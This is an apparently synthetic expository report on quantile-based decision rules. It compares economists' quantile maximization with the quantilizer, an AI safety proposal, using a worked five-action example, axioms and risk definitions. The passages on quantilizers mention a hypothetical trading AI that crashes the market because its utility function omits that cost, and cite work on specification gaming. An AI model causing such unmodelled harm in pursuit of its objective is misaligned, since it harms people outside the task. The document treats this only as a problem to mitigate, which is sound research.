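# Quantile maximizers and quantilizers: how each rule chooses and how each defines risk

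## Background: two decision rules that use quantiles

A decision rule is a method for choosing among actions whose outcomes are uncertain. The standard rule is to maximize expected utility. The chooser gives each possible outcome a number, called its utility, and picks the action with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. Two other rules use quantiles, the points that divide a probability distribution into a lower and an upper part. The best-known quantile is the median, which divides the distribution in half.

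A quantile maximizer picks the action whose outcome distribution has the highest quantile at some fixed level, such as the highest median. A quantilizer draws an action at random from the best fraction of a base distribution. The base distribution is a probability distribution over actions that someone considers acceptably safe, such as the actions a person would be likely to take. Economists developed the quantile maximizer as a model of choice under uncertainty, while the quantilizer is a proposal for AI systems. The names are easy to mix up, but a quantile maximizer applies the quantile to each action's outcomes, and a quantilizer applies it to the actions themselves.

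### Five actions and their distributions

The running example is a menu of five actions. Payoffs are sums of money, and more is better.

- A pays 5 for sure.
- B pays 8 with probability 0.7, and otherwise 0.
- C pays 40 with probability 0.15, and otherwise 1.
- D pays 3 or 6 with equal probability.
- E pays 2 for sure.

An action's outcome distribution is the list of payoffs it can yield, each with its probability. Action A has only one possible payoff, while action B yields 0 with probability 0.3 and 8 with probability 0.7. The arithmetic is the same whether the probabilities are objective odds or the chooser's own beliefs.

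The distribution function contains the same information in another form. For each value, it gives the probability of getting that value or less. B's payoff is never below 0, so its distribution function is 0 for negative values. The function jumps to 0.3 at 0, stays flat until 8, and jumps to 1 there. Its graph is a staircase with a step at each possible payoff, and the height of each step is the probability of that payoff.

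To find a quantile, one reads the staircase from the side. Choose a level τ (tau) between 0 and 1, start at that height on the vertical axis, and move right until you meet the staircase. The payoff at that point is the τ-quantile. Rostek (2010), in *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory*, and Nguyen (2026), in *Spectral Aggregation of Quantile Preferences*, use the same formal definition: the τ-quantile is the smallest value such that the chance of getting that value or less is at least τ. With F for the distribution function,

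Q_τ = min { x : F(x) ≥ τ }.

For B at τ = 0.1, the quantile is 0, because the chance of getting 0 or less is 0.3, which exceeds 0.1. At τ = 0.5, the quantile is 8, because 0.3 is less than 0.5. For C, the chance of getting 1 or less is 0.85, so the quantile is 1 at every level up to 0.85 and 40 at every level above it.

Under this definition, the median of D's two payoffs, 3 and 6, is 3, because the chance of getting 3 or less is exactly 0.5. A school textbook would put the median halfway between them, at 4.5. With a finite list of payoffs, a quantile is always a payoff that the action can yield. This isn't true of an average, since D's expected payoff is 4.5, which D never yields. Caragiannis and Roy (2025), in *Quantile agent utility and implications to randomized social choice*, accordingly speak of judging a lottery by one "representative" outcome.

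| Action | Expected payoff | 0.1-quantile | 0.5-quantile (median) | 0.9-quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 5 for sure | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B: 8 (probability 0.7) or 0 | 5.6 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| C: 40 (probability 0.15) or 1 | 6.85 | 1 | 1 | 40 |
| D: 3 or 6, equal odds | 4.5 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| E: 2 for sure | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

C has the highest expected payoff, 6.85, even though its payoff is just 1 in 85% of cases. The payoff of 40 in the other 15% contributes 6 of the 6.85. A has the highest 0.1-quantile, B the highest median and C the highest 0.9-quantile.

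Manski (1986), in *Ordinal Utility Models of Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, points out that a quantile is also a kind of forecast. Suppose someone must predict C's payoff with a single number and is penalized in proportion to the error, at a rate of 0.9 per unit for guessing too low and 0.1 per unit for guessing too high. A guess of 1 is 39 too low with probability 0.15, for an average penalty of about 5.3. A guess of 40 is 39 too high with probability 0.85, for an average penalty of about 3.3. No number in between does better than 40, so the best guess is 40, which is the 0.9-quantile. If the rate is 0.5 per unit for both kinds of error, the average penalties are about 2.9 and 16.6, and the better guess is 1, the median. If the penalty instead grows with the square of the error, the best guess is the expected payoff.

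### Ordinal and cardinal utility

The expected payoffs in the table measure the value of an outcome in money, so an increase from 0 to 8 counts the same as one from 32 to 40. Many people would reject that measure because the first increase may matter far more to them. Expected-utility theory allows for this by converting each payoff to a utility before averaging. If utility is the square root of the payoff, a payoff of 40 has a utility of about 6.3 and a payoff of 1 has a utility of 1. The expected utilities are then 2.24 for A, 2.09 for D, 1.98 for B, 1.80 for C and 1.41 for E. A becomes the best action, and C drops from first place to fourth.

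Both scales rank the sure outcomes the same way, with 40 above 8 and 8 above 5, and differ only in how much better each is than the next. Ordinal utility gives only the ranking of outcomes, while cardinal utility also gives the relative sizes of the gaps between them. Expected utility depends on those sizes. Its ranking of actions stays the same under a change of units, such as doubling every utility and adding 10, which works like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. As the square root shows, the ranking can change under a transformation that keeps the order of outcomes but alters the relative sizes of the gaps.

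The ranking by medians, however, stays the same under the square root. B's median falls from 8 to 2.83, A's from 5 to 2.24, D's from 3 to 1.73 and E's from 2 to 1.41, while C's stays at 1, so the order is still B, A, D, E, C. Quantile maximization requires only ordinal utility, and Manski and Mullahy (2025), in *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?*, name this as the main reason for studying it.

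The difference matters most where outcomes can be ranked but have no natural distance between them. Rostek's examples include careers, letter grades and quality ratings on websites. We can find the median letter grade just by putting the grades in order. To average them, someone must also decide how far an A lies above a B and a B above a C, and the choice of action may then depend more on that decision than on the grades.

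### Where the quantile sits

A quantile maximizer fixes a level τ and chooses the action whose outcome distribution has the highest τ-quantile. A quantilizer fixes a fraction q, sorts the actions by expected utility, and draws one at random from the best fraction q of the base distribution.

The quantile maximizer computes a quantile of each action's outcome distribution and compares the results. The probabilities in each distribution describe how the world may turn out if the chooser takes that action. The choice itself is not random, so with τ = 0.5 the quantile maximizer always takes B.

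For the quantilizer, the relevant probabilities are those of the actions. Suppose the base distribution gives each of the five actions a probability of 0.2, and utility equals money. The quantilizer compares the actions only by their expected payoffs, which are, in ascending order: 2 for E, 4.5 for D, 5 for A, 5.6 for B and 6.85 for C. With q = 0.4, the best 40 percent of the base distribution consists of B and C, and the quantilizer takes each with probability 0.5. The cut-off of 5 is also a quantile. It is the 0.6-quantile of expected payoff across actions, because 60 percent of the base distribution lies at or below it.

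Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, defines the quantilizer in full and describes its two extremes. At q = 1, the quantilizer copies the base distribution. As q approaches 0, it converges on the action with the highest expected utility among those that have nonzero probability under the base distribution.

A quantilizer therefore still needs cardinal utility. The shape of an action's outcome distribution affects the draw only through the average, so C's 0.85 chance of paying 1 does not count against it once C has the highest average. If utility is the square root of money instead of money itself, the best 40 percent consists of A and D and the quantilizer never takes B or C, so it does not protect against mistakes about the gaps between outcomes.

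The quantilizer addresses a risk that the table does not show, the risk of hidden cost. A hidden cost is harm that an action causes but the chooser's utility function does not count. Jessica Taylor, who proposed the quantilizer in 2015, was concerned with utility functions that leave something out. *New paper*, the announcement of Taylor's work by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, gives the example of a system whose task is to win money on the stock market and whose utility function has no term for causing a market crash. A maximizer of expected utility has no reason to avoid the crash. The quantilizer does not detect this hidden cost either, but it limits how much hidden cost to expect by staying close to the base distribution. A quantile maximizer offers no such limit, since it too can pick a disastrous action if the disaster is missing from the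 outcomes it ranks. For a quantile maximizer, risk means the spread of the outcomes that the chooser does count, and researchers compare the risk of two actions by checking whether their distribution functions cross exactly once.

### Names and numbers

Terms vary across the literature. Manski's "quantile utility", Rostek's "quantile maximization" and Nguyen's "quantile preferences" all refer to the same rule. Taylor's full name for the other rule is "expected utility quantilization", and Carey calls q the "leniency". In this report, a "quantile maximizer" is a chooser who compares quantiles of outcomes, and a "quantilizer" is one who draws from the top of a base distribution.

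The parameters are even easier to confuse than the names, because lowering them has opposite effects on caution. A lower τ makes a quantile maximizer more cautious, because it then compares actions by how they do when things go badly. A lower q makes a quantilizer less cautious, because it narrows the draw to actions that score higher on a utility function that may be wrong. From the menu, a quantile maximizer with τ = 0.1 chooses A, the sure 5. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 and equal base probabilities always chooses C, because C alone fills the best 20 percent of the base distribution.

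Quantiles are also used in practical decisions that don't strictly follow either rule. De Castro, Galvao and colleagues (2020), in *Do People Maximize Quantiles?*, mention banking, where Value at Risk is a quantile of losses, and the oil and mining industries, which plan around the probability of exceeding a given level of production. Rostek observes that practitioners typically use Value at Risk as a constraint, ruling out portfolios that fail it and then choosing the one with the highest mean from the rest.

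### Origins

Manski, then at the University of Wisconsin, set out the quantile maximizer in the working paper of July 1986, and the journal *Theory and Decision* published the work as Manski (1988), *Ordinal utility models of decision making under uncertainty*. Manski asked whether any reasonable model of choice under uncertainty could do without cardinal utility, and found two. One maximizes a quantile and seemed to be new. The other maximizes the probability of ending above a fixed threshold and goes back at least to the mathematician Harald Cramér in 1930. In the working paper, Manski presented both as alternatives to expected utility, but did not claim that they were generally superior to it or that they fixed its known failures to describe behavior.

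The working paper also gives no axioms, which are conditions on a person's preferences that all hold exactly when the person follows the rule. Rostek gave five in 2010 and showed that they determine a single τ for each chooser. Two much older rules are the end points of the family. Choosing the action with the best worst-case outcome is quantile maximization with τ = 0, and choosing the action with the best possible outcome is quantile maximization with τ = 1. Nguyen surveys later work that extended the model to decisions over time and tested it in laboratories and on investment data.

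The quantilizer has a shorter history. *Quantilization*, an entry on LessWrong, the online forum where much of the discussion took place, dates Taylor's first post on the subject to 28 September 2015. The paper, *Quantilizers: A safer alternative to maximizers for limited optimization*, appeared at a workshop on AI, ethics and society at the AAAI-16 conference. In the 2019 post *When to use quantilization*, Carey ranked the idea among the best innovations in AI safety and said the field had paid it little attention. The LessWrong entry, last edited in December 2024, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a design that anyone could build.

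## How a quantile maximizer ranks actions

A quantile maximizer with level τ prefers action f to action g exactly when f has the higher τ-quantile. With F and G for the distribution functions of the utility that f and g yield, and ≻ for strict preference,

f ≻ g if and only if Q_τ(F) > Q_τ(G).

If the two quantiles are equal, the chooser is indifferent. The table below applies the rule to the five actions on the menu, with money as utility. Four rows cover every τ between 0 and 1, because an action's quantile changes only where τ passes the height of a step in its distribution function.

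| Level τ | A | B | C | D | E | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.3 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | A |
| Above 0.3, up to 0.5 | 5 | 8 | 1 | 3 | 2 | B |
| Above 0.5, up to 0.85 | 5 | 8 | 1 | 6 | 2 | B |
| Above 0.85 | 5 | 8 | 40 | 6 | 2 | C |

The quantile maximizer switches from A to B just above level 0.3, which is B's chance of yielding nothing, and from B to C just above 0.85, which is C's chance of yielding only 1. It does not choose D or E at any level.

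At τ = 1, the quantile is the best payoff the action can yield, because that is the smallest value the payoff is certain not to exceed. The usual definition doesn't work at τ = 0, because the chance of getting x or less is at least 0 for every x, so there is no smallest x. For this case, Rostek separately defines the 0-quantile as the worst payoff that has a positive probability. A chooser with τ = 0 therefore picks the action with the best worst case, a rule known as maxmin, and takes A, which never pays less than 5. A chooser with τ = 1 picks the action with the best possible outcome, a rule known as maxmax, and takes C.

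Neither extreme depends on how likely an outcome is. C would remain the maxmax choice even if its chance of paying 40 fell from 15 percent to one in a million, and a strict maxmin chooser, as Rostek remarks, would never invest or drive a car. An older compromise, from the economist Leonid Hurwicz, scores each action by a weighted average of its worst and best payoffs. It also ignores the probabilities, and its ranking depends on the utility scale. With equal weights, A scores 5 and B scores 4, but if utility is the square of the payoff, A scores 25 and B scores 32. Ranking by a quantile between 0 and 1 uses the probabilities and does not depend on the scale.

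### Why only the ranking of outcomes matters

The proof of that last point, which Manski gives, is short. Let F be the distribution function of an action's utility, and let m be any strictly increasing function that converts the old utilities into new ones. The new utility is at most m(t) exactly when the old utility is at most t, so the two events have the same probability. With H for the new distribution function, H(m(t)) = F(t). The steps of the staircase keep their heights and slide to new positions, in the same order. The first position at which H reaches height τ is therefore the new position of the point at which F reached it:

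Q_τ(H) = m(Q_τ(F)).

Because this holds for every action and m preserves order, an action that had a higher τ-quantile than another before the change still has the higher one afterwards. The square root preserves order, so it left the menu's ranking by medians unchanged.

The same property lets the rule handle outcomes that have an order but no units, such as letter grades. Suppose one restaurant is reliably good, while another is excellent with probability 0.6 and poor with probability 0.4. A median maximizer picks the second restaurant, and a chooser with τ = 0.3 picks the first. Expected utility requires a number for "good" on a scale from poor (0) to excellent (1), and it favors the reliable restaurant only if that number is above 0.6. Caragiannis and Roy study lotteries over options of this kind. Such lotteries are usually compared by stochastic dominance, which ranks one above another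 only when everyone who agrees on the order of the options would accept that ranking. Dominance therefore leaves many pairs unranked, including these two restaurants, whereas a quantile maximizer can compare any two lotteries.

Rostek sees a use for this even where the gaps between outcomes can be measured. For example, an adviser may have to make one recommendation to many people, knowing only that they all prefer more to less. A quantile also exists for every distribution, unlike an average, as Manski and Mullahy point out. A game that pays 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on has an infinite expected payoff but a median of 2.

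### Dominance, ties and a repair

Action f weakly dominates g if, for every value, f's chance of ending at that value or lower is no greater than g's. On the menu, both A and D weakly dominate E. Manski calls respect for weak dominance perhaps the most basic criterion of reasonableness, and a quantile maximizer meets it at every level τ. An action's τ-quantile is the lowest value at which its chance of ending there or lower is at least τ. If f weakly dominates g, then g's chance reaches τ at the same value as f's or a lower one, so g cannot have the higher quantile.

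Strong dominance also requires F to lie strictly below G somewhere, and a quantile maximizer does not always strictly prefer an action that strongly dominates another. Suppose B+ pays 8 with probability 0.8, instead of B's 0.7, and otherwise pays 0. Anyone who likes money should prefer B+ to B, but both have a median of 8, so a median maximizer is indifferent between them. A quantile maximizer strictly prefers B+ only if τ is above 0.2 and no higher than 0.3, because at those levels the quantile is 8 for B+ and 0 for B.

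Manski attributes such ties to the chooser ignoring the shape of a distribution above and below the quantile. Ties are most common when there are few possible payoffs, because a quantile then stays the same over a range of τ. If both distribution functions are continuous and F lies strictly below G except at one point where they touch, the chooser is indifferent only if τ equals their shared value at that point.

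Manski resolves ties by comparing the tied actions at another quantile. The chooser has a sequence of quantile levels, compares two actions at the first, and moves to the next level only if they tie, as in alphabetizing words. With the sequence 0.5, 0.25, B+ and B tie at the median, and the chooser then picks B+ because its 0.25 quantile is higher. Preferences under this sequential rule still depend only on the ranking of outcomes.

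The sequence works in general because of a theorem that Levy and Kroll proved in 1978, which Manski and Mullahy cite. One distribution strongly dominates another if and only if all its quantiles are at least as high and at least one is higher. A strongly dominant action therefore never loses at any level in the sequence, and it wins at the first level where the quantiles differ. A short sequence may not include such a level. If B's chance of paying 8 rises only from 0.7 to 0.72, the quantiles differ only above 0.28 and up to 0.3, so the sequence 0.5, 0.25 misses the improvement. An infinite sequence that includes every fraction between 0 and 1 always reaches a level where the quantiles differ, because quantiles that differ at one level also differ at the levels just below it. However, a single number τ no longer describes a chooser who uses a sequence.

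### Rostek's five axioms

So far, the probabilities and the level τ have been given. Rostek instead starts only with a person's preferences among acts. An act assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world, and an event is a set of states. For example, choosing a crop is an act that assigns a harvest to each kind of weather. The statistician Leonard Savage used this framework in 1954 to derive expected utility. Rostek numbers the axioms as Savage did but includes no counterpart to Savage's axiom closest to the independence axiom.

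Three of the five axioms are fairly routine. Under Ordering, the person can compare any two acts, and if f is at least as good as g and g is at least as good as h, then f is at least as good as h. Under Non-degeneracy, the person strictly prefers at least one act to another. Event Continuity concerns acts with two outcomes. If the person strictly prefers one such act to another, it must be possible to divide the set of states into finitely many pieces, each so small that changing the outcome on any one of them would leave the preference unchanged. This implies that there are infinitely many states.

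Pivotal Monotonicity is the axiom that makes a person a quantile maximizer. It requires every act to have a pivotal event, on which the act yields a single outcome that determines the value of the whole act. Rostek sums up a quantile maximizer's behavior as "pick a typical outcome and discard the tails". Suppose a crop earns 0 in a dry year, 5 in an ordinary year and 12 in a wet year, and the ordinary year is pivotal for the farmer. Wet-year earnings can change to any amount of 5 or more, and dry-year earnings to any amount of 5 or less, including a loss, without affecting how the farmer ranks the crop. If ordinary-year earnings rise from 5 to 6, however, the farmer values the crop more.

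Which year counts as "typical" depends on τ, and it need not be the average or most likely one. If the farmer thinks that a dry year has probability 0.2, an ordinary year 0.5 and a wet year 0.3, the dry year is pivotal for τ up to 0.2, the ordinary year for τ above 0.2 and up to 0.7, and the wet year for higher τ. Pivotal Monotonicity is stated without probabilities or τ, and Rostek later derives both from the preferences. Given Ordering and Non-degeneracy, the axiom is equivalent to requiring that the preference between two acts stay the same when the outcomes of both are replaced in a way that keeps the order of the outcomes. It therefore restates the ordinal property from the previous pages for someone whose beliefs are still unknown.

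Comparative Probability is about a quantile maximizer's beliefs about how likely events are. To find out which of two events a person considers more likely, we usually offer the same prize on either event and see which bet the person takes. This test is too coarse for a quantile maximizer. Suppose a median maximizer gives event E a probability of 0.3 and event F a probability of 0.2. The median result of either bet is no prize, so the person is indifferent. In general, when a person maximizes the τ-quantile, the test only separates events with a probability above 1 − τ from the rest.

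Rostek avoids this problem by adding a third event to both bets. If G has a probability of 0.25 and does not overlap with E or F, then "E or G" has a probability of 0.55 and "F or G" has 0.45. The median result is now the prize in the first bet and nothing in the second, so the choice shows that E is more likely than F. Comparative Probability guarantees that no other third event would produce the opposite ranking of E and F. In terms of acts, if a person prefers having the better outcome on E to having it on F, changing the outcomes outside E and F must not strictly reverse that preference.

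Someone who dislikes unknown odds could fail this condition. Imagine an urn with 100 balls, of which 50 are red or green and 50 are blue or yellow, but the split within each pair is unknown. This person may prefer a prize for drawing "red or green" to one for drawing "blue or green", because only the first has known odds. That choice suggests they consider red more likely than blue. But they may also prefer "blue or yellow" to "red or yellow" for the same reason, which suggests they consider blue more likely than red, so no set of probabilities fits both choices.

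Rostek shows that Comparative Probability does nothing more than rule out such patterns. A person who satisfies the other four axioms still maximizes a quantile, but with beliefs in the form of a capacity. A capacity gives each event a weight, and a larger event never weighs less than a smaller one inside it, but the weights of separate events need not add up. Researchers could therefore use the axiom as a test when they ask survey respondents about their expectations. The quantile form comes from ordinality, and beliefs that add up are a separate assumption. Two other results support this. Chambers, in *Quantiles and Medians*, found that when no probabilities are given, the criteria that are ordinal and monotonic are exactly the quantiles with respect to capacities. *Quantiles under ambiguity and risk sharing* (2024) also derives quantiles with respect to capacities from ordinality.

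### The theorem, and when beliefs are unique

By Rostek's representation theorem, a person's preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are a level τ, beliefs about events and a utility function such that the person ranks acts by the τ-quantile of their utility. The level τ is unique, and the utility function is only ordinal. The theorem also includes a technical condition that ensures numbers can represent the ranking of outcomes. This condition holds whenever the set of outcomes is finite.

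For τ strictly between 0 and 1, the beliefs are a unique probability measure. An observer who saw enough of the person's choices could work out exactly how likely the person considers each event, even though each choice depends on a single quantile. This is impossible for τ equal to 0 or 1. A maxmin chooser values B at 0 whether the chance of getting 0 is 30 percent or 1 percent, and adding a third event to two bets does not help the observer, because the chooser still looks only at the worst outcome. The observer can tell from such choices whether the person considers an event possible, and can sometimes tell that the person considers an event more likely than a smaller one inside it. But for two possible events that do not overlap, the observer cannot tell which the person considers more likely, so many different capacities fit the same behavior.

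The theorem does not apply to a finite set of states, because Event Continuity requires infinitely many. In *Static and Dynamic Quantile Preferences*, de Castro and Galvao (2018) give a different set of axioms for finitely many states. They study the quantile model partly because it separates a person's tastes from their beliefs.

### Why ordinal criteria lead to quantiles

Chambers (2009), in *An axiomatization of quantiles on the domain of distribution functions*, showed that quantiles are the only criteria that satisfy ordinal covariance, monotonicity and upper semicontinuity. Here the probabilities are given, and a criterion is any function that assigns a number to each distribution of outcomes. Ordinal covariance requires that if a continuous, strictly increasing function rescales the outcomes, the same function rescales the criterion's value. Monotonicity requires that a distribution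 never get a lower value than one it weakly dominates. Upper semicontinuity is a technical condition that rules out jumps in one direction.

The word "essentially" allows for cases like the median of D. The definition used here gives the lower payoff, 3, but a definition that gives the upper payoff, 6, is also ordinal.

*One axiom to rule them all* (Fadina, Liu and Wang, 2022) proves a closely related theorem, and the proof shows why ordinality is so restrictive. Its first step is that an action's value can't fall in a gap between possible payoffs. D pays 3 or 6, so its average of 4.5 falls in a gap. Suppose a function bends the scale between 3 and 6, moving 4.5 to 3.75, and leaves the rest of the scale alone. D still pays 3 or 6, so its distribution and its value must stay the same. But if an ordinal criterion gave D the value 4.5, that value would have to move to 3.75, a contradiction.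 The average is therefore not ordinal, and neither is any other criterion whose value falls in a gap.

The next step of the proof applies the criterion to the uniform distribution between 0 and 1, where its value must be some number p in that range. Every bounded distribution whose quantiles rise without jumps can be made by rescaling this one with the function that maps each level to the quantile at that level. By ordinality, the criterion's value for each rescaled distribution is its p-quantile, with the same p for all of them. The rest of the proof extends the result to distributions with gaps.

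Fadina and colleagues also strengthen the first of Chambers's conditions slightly, by extending it to rescaling functions that are flat in places and so treat some different outcomes as equal. Monotonicity and semicontinuity then follow from the conditions and don't have to be assumed. Their result is a little weaker for preferences than for numerical criteria, because it also allows a person who is indifferent to everything and one who minimizes a quantile. Requiring preferences to respect weak dominance rules out the person who minimizes a quantile.

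A criterion can ignore the tails without being a quantile. Bellini and Peri (2021), in *An axiomatization of Λ-quantiles*, study a condition called locality, under which moving probability around entirely above or entirely below the criterion's value leaves that value unchanged. Locality also permits a level that varies with the payoff. Suppose the level is 0.5 for payoffs below 4 and 0.1 for payoffs of 4 or more. B's distribution function is 0.3 from 0 up to 8, so it first meets the required level at 4, which is B's value. That puts B second on the menu, behind A. If every payoff is ten times as large, B's value is still 4 and B comes last. The criterion is therefore not ordinal, because its ranking depends on where payoffs fall relative to the fixed number 4. Bellini and Liebrich (2026), in *Lambda-quantiles under the microscope*, measure degrees of ordinality by the set of rescalings that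 a criterion respects. A criterion with a constant level respects all of them, while one whose level strictly rises or falls with the payoff respects only the rescaling that changes nothing.

### The utility mass rule

Manski's other ordinal rule does give one outcome a special status. A utility mass maximizer fixes a target T and picks the action with the greatest chance of ending above it. In symbols, the chooser maximizes

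R_T(F) = 1 − F(T).

A ranks first on the menu for a target of 4, which it is certain to exceed. B ranks first for a target of 7, which it has a 0.7 chance of exceeding, and C ranks first for a target of 10, which only C can exceed.

A quantile maximizer fixes a probability τ and picks the action with the highest τ-quantile, while a utility mass maximizer fixes an outcome T and picks the action most likely to end above it. The two rules are related because an action's τ-quantile is above T exactly when its chance of ending above T is greater than 1 − τ. For example, B's median of 8 is above 7, and its chance of ending above 7 is 0.7, which is greater than 0.5.

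The utility mass rule needs only a ranking of outcomes, provided that the target is rescaled with the payoffs. If all payoffs on the menu halve and the target stays at 7, the choice changes from B to C, because B's payoff is now at most 4. If the target halves too, the choice is still B. The rule is therefore not a counterexample to Chambers's theorem, in which the outcomes change and the criterion stays fixed. If a student wants to maximize the chance of a grade above C, the target is itself a grade, so the numbers assigned to the grades don't affect the decision.

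This rule respects weak dominance because a lower F(T) means a higher score. Ties are even more common than under the quantile rule. With a target of 7, A, D and E all score 0, although A's payoff is more than twice E's. Manski again addresses this with a sequence, this time of targets.

Manski applies both rules to a person who must decide how many independent offers to seek, at a cost of c each, and will keep only the best. Let H be the distribution function of a single offer. The best of n offers is at most x only if all n are, which has probability H(x)ⁿ. After costs, the chance of ending above a target T is 1 − H(T + cn)ⁿ, and the τ-quantile is the τ^(1/n)-quantile of H, minus cn. If offers are spread evenly between 0 and 100 and each costs 5, the median result is 45 with one offer, 60.7 with two, 64.4 with three and 64.1 with four, so a median maximizer seeks three. A utility mass maximizer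 with a target of 60 seeks four, for a 59 percent chance of success. Maximizing expected utility requires the expected value of the best offer, which generally depends on n and H in a more complicated way. However, Manski found that lotteries whose prizes are themselves lotteries are easier to analyze with averages than with either ordinal rule.

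## How riskiness is defined through downside risk and upside chance

As τ rises, a quantile maximizer's choice from the menu moves from A to B and then to C, which looks like a growing appetite for risk. The usual measures of risk, however, do not suit a chooser who uses only the ranking of outcomes. Variance, for example, depends on the distances between payoffs, so it is undefined for letter grades. A suitable definition must give the same answer under every rescaling that keeps outcomes in order. Manski's does, because it depends only on how two distribution functions cross.

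### Single crossing

Let F and G be the distribution functions of the utility that two actions yield. Manski calls the action with G riskier than the action with F if there is a value s such that

F(t) ≤ G(t) for all t < s, and F(t) ≥ G(t) for all t > s.

The riskier action is at least as likely to yield any given value below s or less, and at least as likely to yield more than any given value above s. On a graph, F starts no higher than G and crosses it once from below, so the condition is called single crossing.

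For A and B, s is 5. From 0 up to 5, A's distribution function is 0 and B's is 0.3. From 5 up to 8, A's is 1 and B's is 0.3. The two are equal everywhere else, so B is riskier than A. Taking the square root of every payoff moves the crossing but doesn't change the heights of the steps, so B is still riskier.

Rostek describes the same condition as downside risk relative to an outcome x. Action g involves more downside risk than action f with respect to x if g is at least as likely to end below x, and below each outcome worse than x, and also at least as likely to end above x, and above each outcome better than x. B has a 0.3 chance of paying less than 5 and a 0.7 chance of paying more. A has no chance of either, so B involves more downside risk with respect to 5. (In expected-utility theory, "downside risk" can also refer to the third derivative of the utility function, which is a different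 idea.)

The name refers only to losses, but half of the condition concerns gains, so Rostek also describes the riskier action as having both more downside risk and more upside chance. A chooser with a lower τ protects against downside risk more often and takes upside chances less often.

Choosing B over A means accepting a 0.3 chance of getting 0 instead of 5 for a 0.7 chance of getting 8. B's τ-quantile is 0 for τ up to 0.3 and 8 for higher τ, so a quantile maximizer chooses A if τ is at most 0.3 and B if it is higher. In effect, a quantile maximizer ignores an action's worst outcomes as long as their total probability is less than τ.

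### Why a lower τ means more aversion to downside risk

Rostek observes that a quantile maximizer with a lower τ is weakly more averse to downside risk, which Manski had proved earlier. Manski and Mullahy give the proof in its simplest form. Suppose two actions have distribution functions that rise continuously and cross at height p*. Below p*, the less risky action's function lies further to the right, so that action has the higher τ-quantile for every τ below p*. The riskier action has the higher τ-quantile for every τ above p*, and a maximizer with τ equal to p* is indifferent.

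When payoffs are discrete, one function can jump past the other without equaling it at the crossing, as happens with A and B at 5. Manski's general proof therefore replaces p* with G(s), the riskier action's chance of a payoff of s or lower.

If τ is at most G(s), then G reaches τ at or before s, so Q_τ(G) ≤ s. At every value below Q_τ(G), G is less than τ and F is no greater than G, so F is also less than τ. Therefore Q_τ(F) ≥ Q_τ(G), and the chooser weakly prefers the less risky action.

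If τ is greater than G(s), then Q_τ(G) lies above s. At Q_τ(G), G is at least τ and F is at least as high as G, so F is also at least τ. Therefore Q_τ(F) ≤ Q_τ(G), and the chooser weakly prefers the riskier action.

If two choosers have different levels and the one with the higher τ strictly prefers the less risky action, that τ is at most G(s). The lower τ is then below G(s), so the other chooser weakly prefers the same action. The two can also disagree, as when both choose between a sure payment and a bet that pays less than that amount with probability p and more otherwise, where p is at least the lower τ but below the higher one. The chooser with the lower τ takes the payment and the other takes the bet.

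The result holds only weakly because of ties. Suppose action K pays 2 or 6 with equal probability, and action L pays 1 with probability 0.25, 3 with probability 0.25 and 6 with probability 0.5. L is riskier than K, with the crossing at 2. A chooser with τ = 0.4 strictly prefers L, because the 0.4 quantile is 3 for L and 2 for K. A chooser with τ = 0.9 is indifferent, because the 0.9 quantile is 6 for both. Raising τ can therefore remove a strict preference for the riskier action, but can never reverse it.

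Ties also cause a problem for Rostek's definition of "more risk-averse". The definition requires the more cautious chooser to weakly prefer the less risky action whenever the bolder chooser does. The chooser with τ = 0.9 is indifferent and so weakly prefers K, but the more cautious chooser with τ = 0.4 does not. The definition works for all pairs if the bolder chooser's preference must be strict.

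The problem disappears when one of the two actions is a sure amount. In the 2020 paper, de Castro and colleagues call one person more averse to uncertainty than another if the first prefers a sure amount to a gamble whenever the second does. They prove that for quantile maximizers this is equivalent to having a lower τ. A quantile maximizer weakly prefers a sure amount to a gamble exactly when the amount is at least as high as the gamble's τ-quantile, and lowering τ never raises that quantile.

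### Minmax spreads

Single crossing is a way to compare two given distributions. Manski also shows how to make a riskier distribution from a given one by making its low values lower and its high values higher.

A minmax spread, Manski's term, combines a payoff S with an independently drawn number N. The new payoff is the smaller of the two, min(S, N), when S is at or below a cut-off s, and the larger, max(S, N), when S is above it. For example, D pays 3 or 6 with equal probability. If the cut-off is 4 and N is 0 or 10 with equal probability, a payoff of 3 falls to 0 half the time, and a payoff of 6 rises to 10 half the time. The result pays 0, 3, 6 or 10, each with probability 0.25, and is riskier than D.

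Manski also proves a converse. If F crosses G from below at s and the two functions are equal at s, some choice of N turns F into G. The proof gives N the distribution G and always draws S and N at the same quantile level of their own distributions. When S is at or below the cut-off, N is no higher than S, so the minimum is N. When S is above the cut-off, N is no lower than S, so the maximum is N. The new payoff is therefore always N, which has distribution G.

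The two distribution functions must be equal at the cut-off. A's jumps from 0 to 1 at 5, so it never equals B's value of 0.3. A minmax spread of A can either lower its only payoff or raise it, depending on the cut-off, but not both, so B is not a minmax spread of A. Manski and Mullahy omit the equality condition when they summarize the result, which makes no difference for the continuous distributions in their proof.

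### Quantile-preserving spreads, and actions that are each riskier than the other

Manski notes the curiosity that, under the single-crossing definition, any two different sure payoffs are each riskier than the other. For example, A pays 5 for sure and E pays 2. With s = 5, E counts as riskier than A because it is more likely to end below 5 and no less likely to end above it. With s = 2, A counts as riskier than E because it is more likely to end above 2 and no less likely to end below it.

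This happens because both inequalities in the definition allow equality. The proof about τ still works, since both crossings imply that choosers at every τ above 0 prefer A. But A always pays more than E, and nobody would ordinarily call it riskier.

Mendelson (1987), in *Quantile-preserving spread*, proposed a closely related definition that excludes this case. As restated by De Castro, Galvao and Nunes (2025) in *Dynamic economics with quantile preferences*, Y is a quantile-preserving spread of X if, for some τ between 0 and 1, both have the same τ-quantile q, Y's distribution function is at least as high as X's below q, and it is no higher than X's above q. Every quantile of A is 5 and every quantile of E is 2, so they have no quantile in common and neither is a spread of the other.

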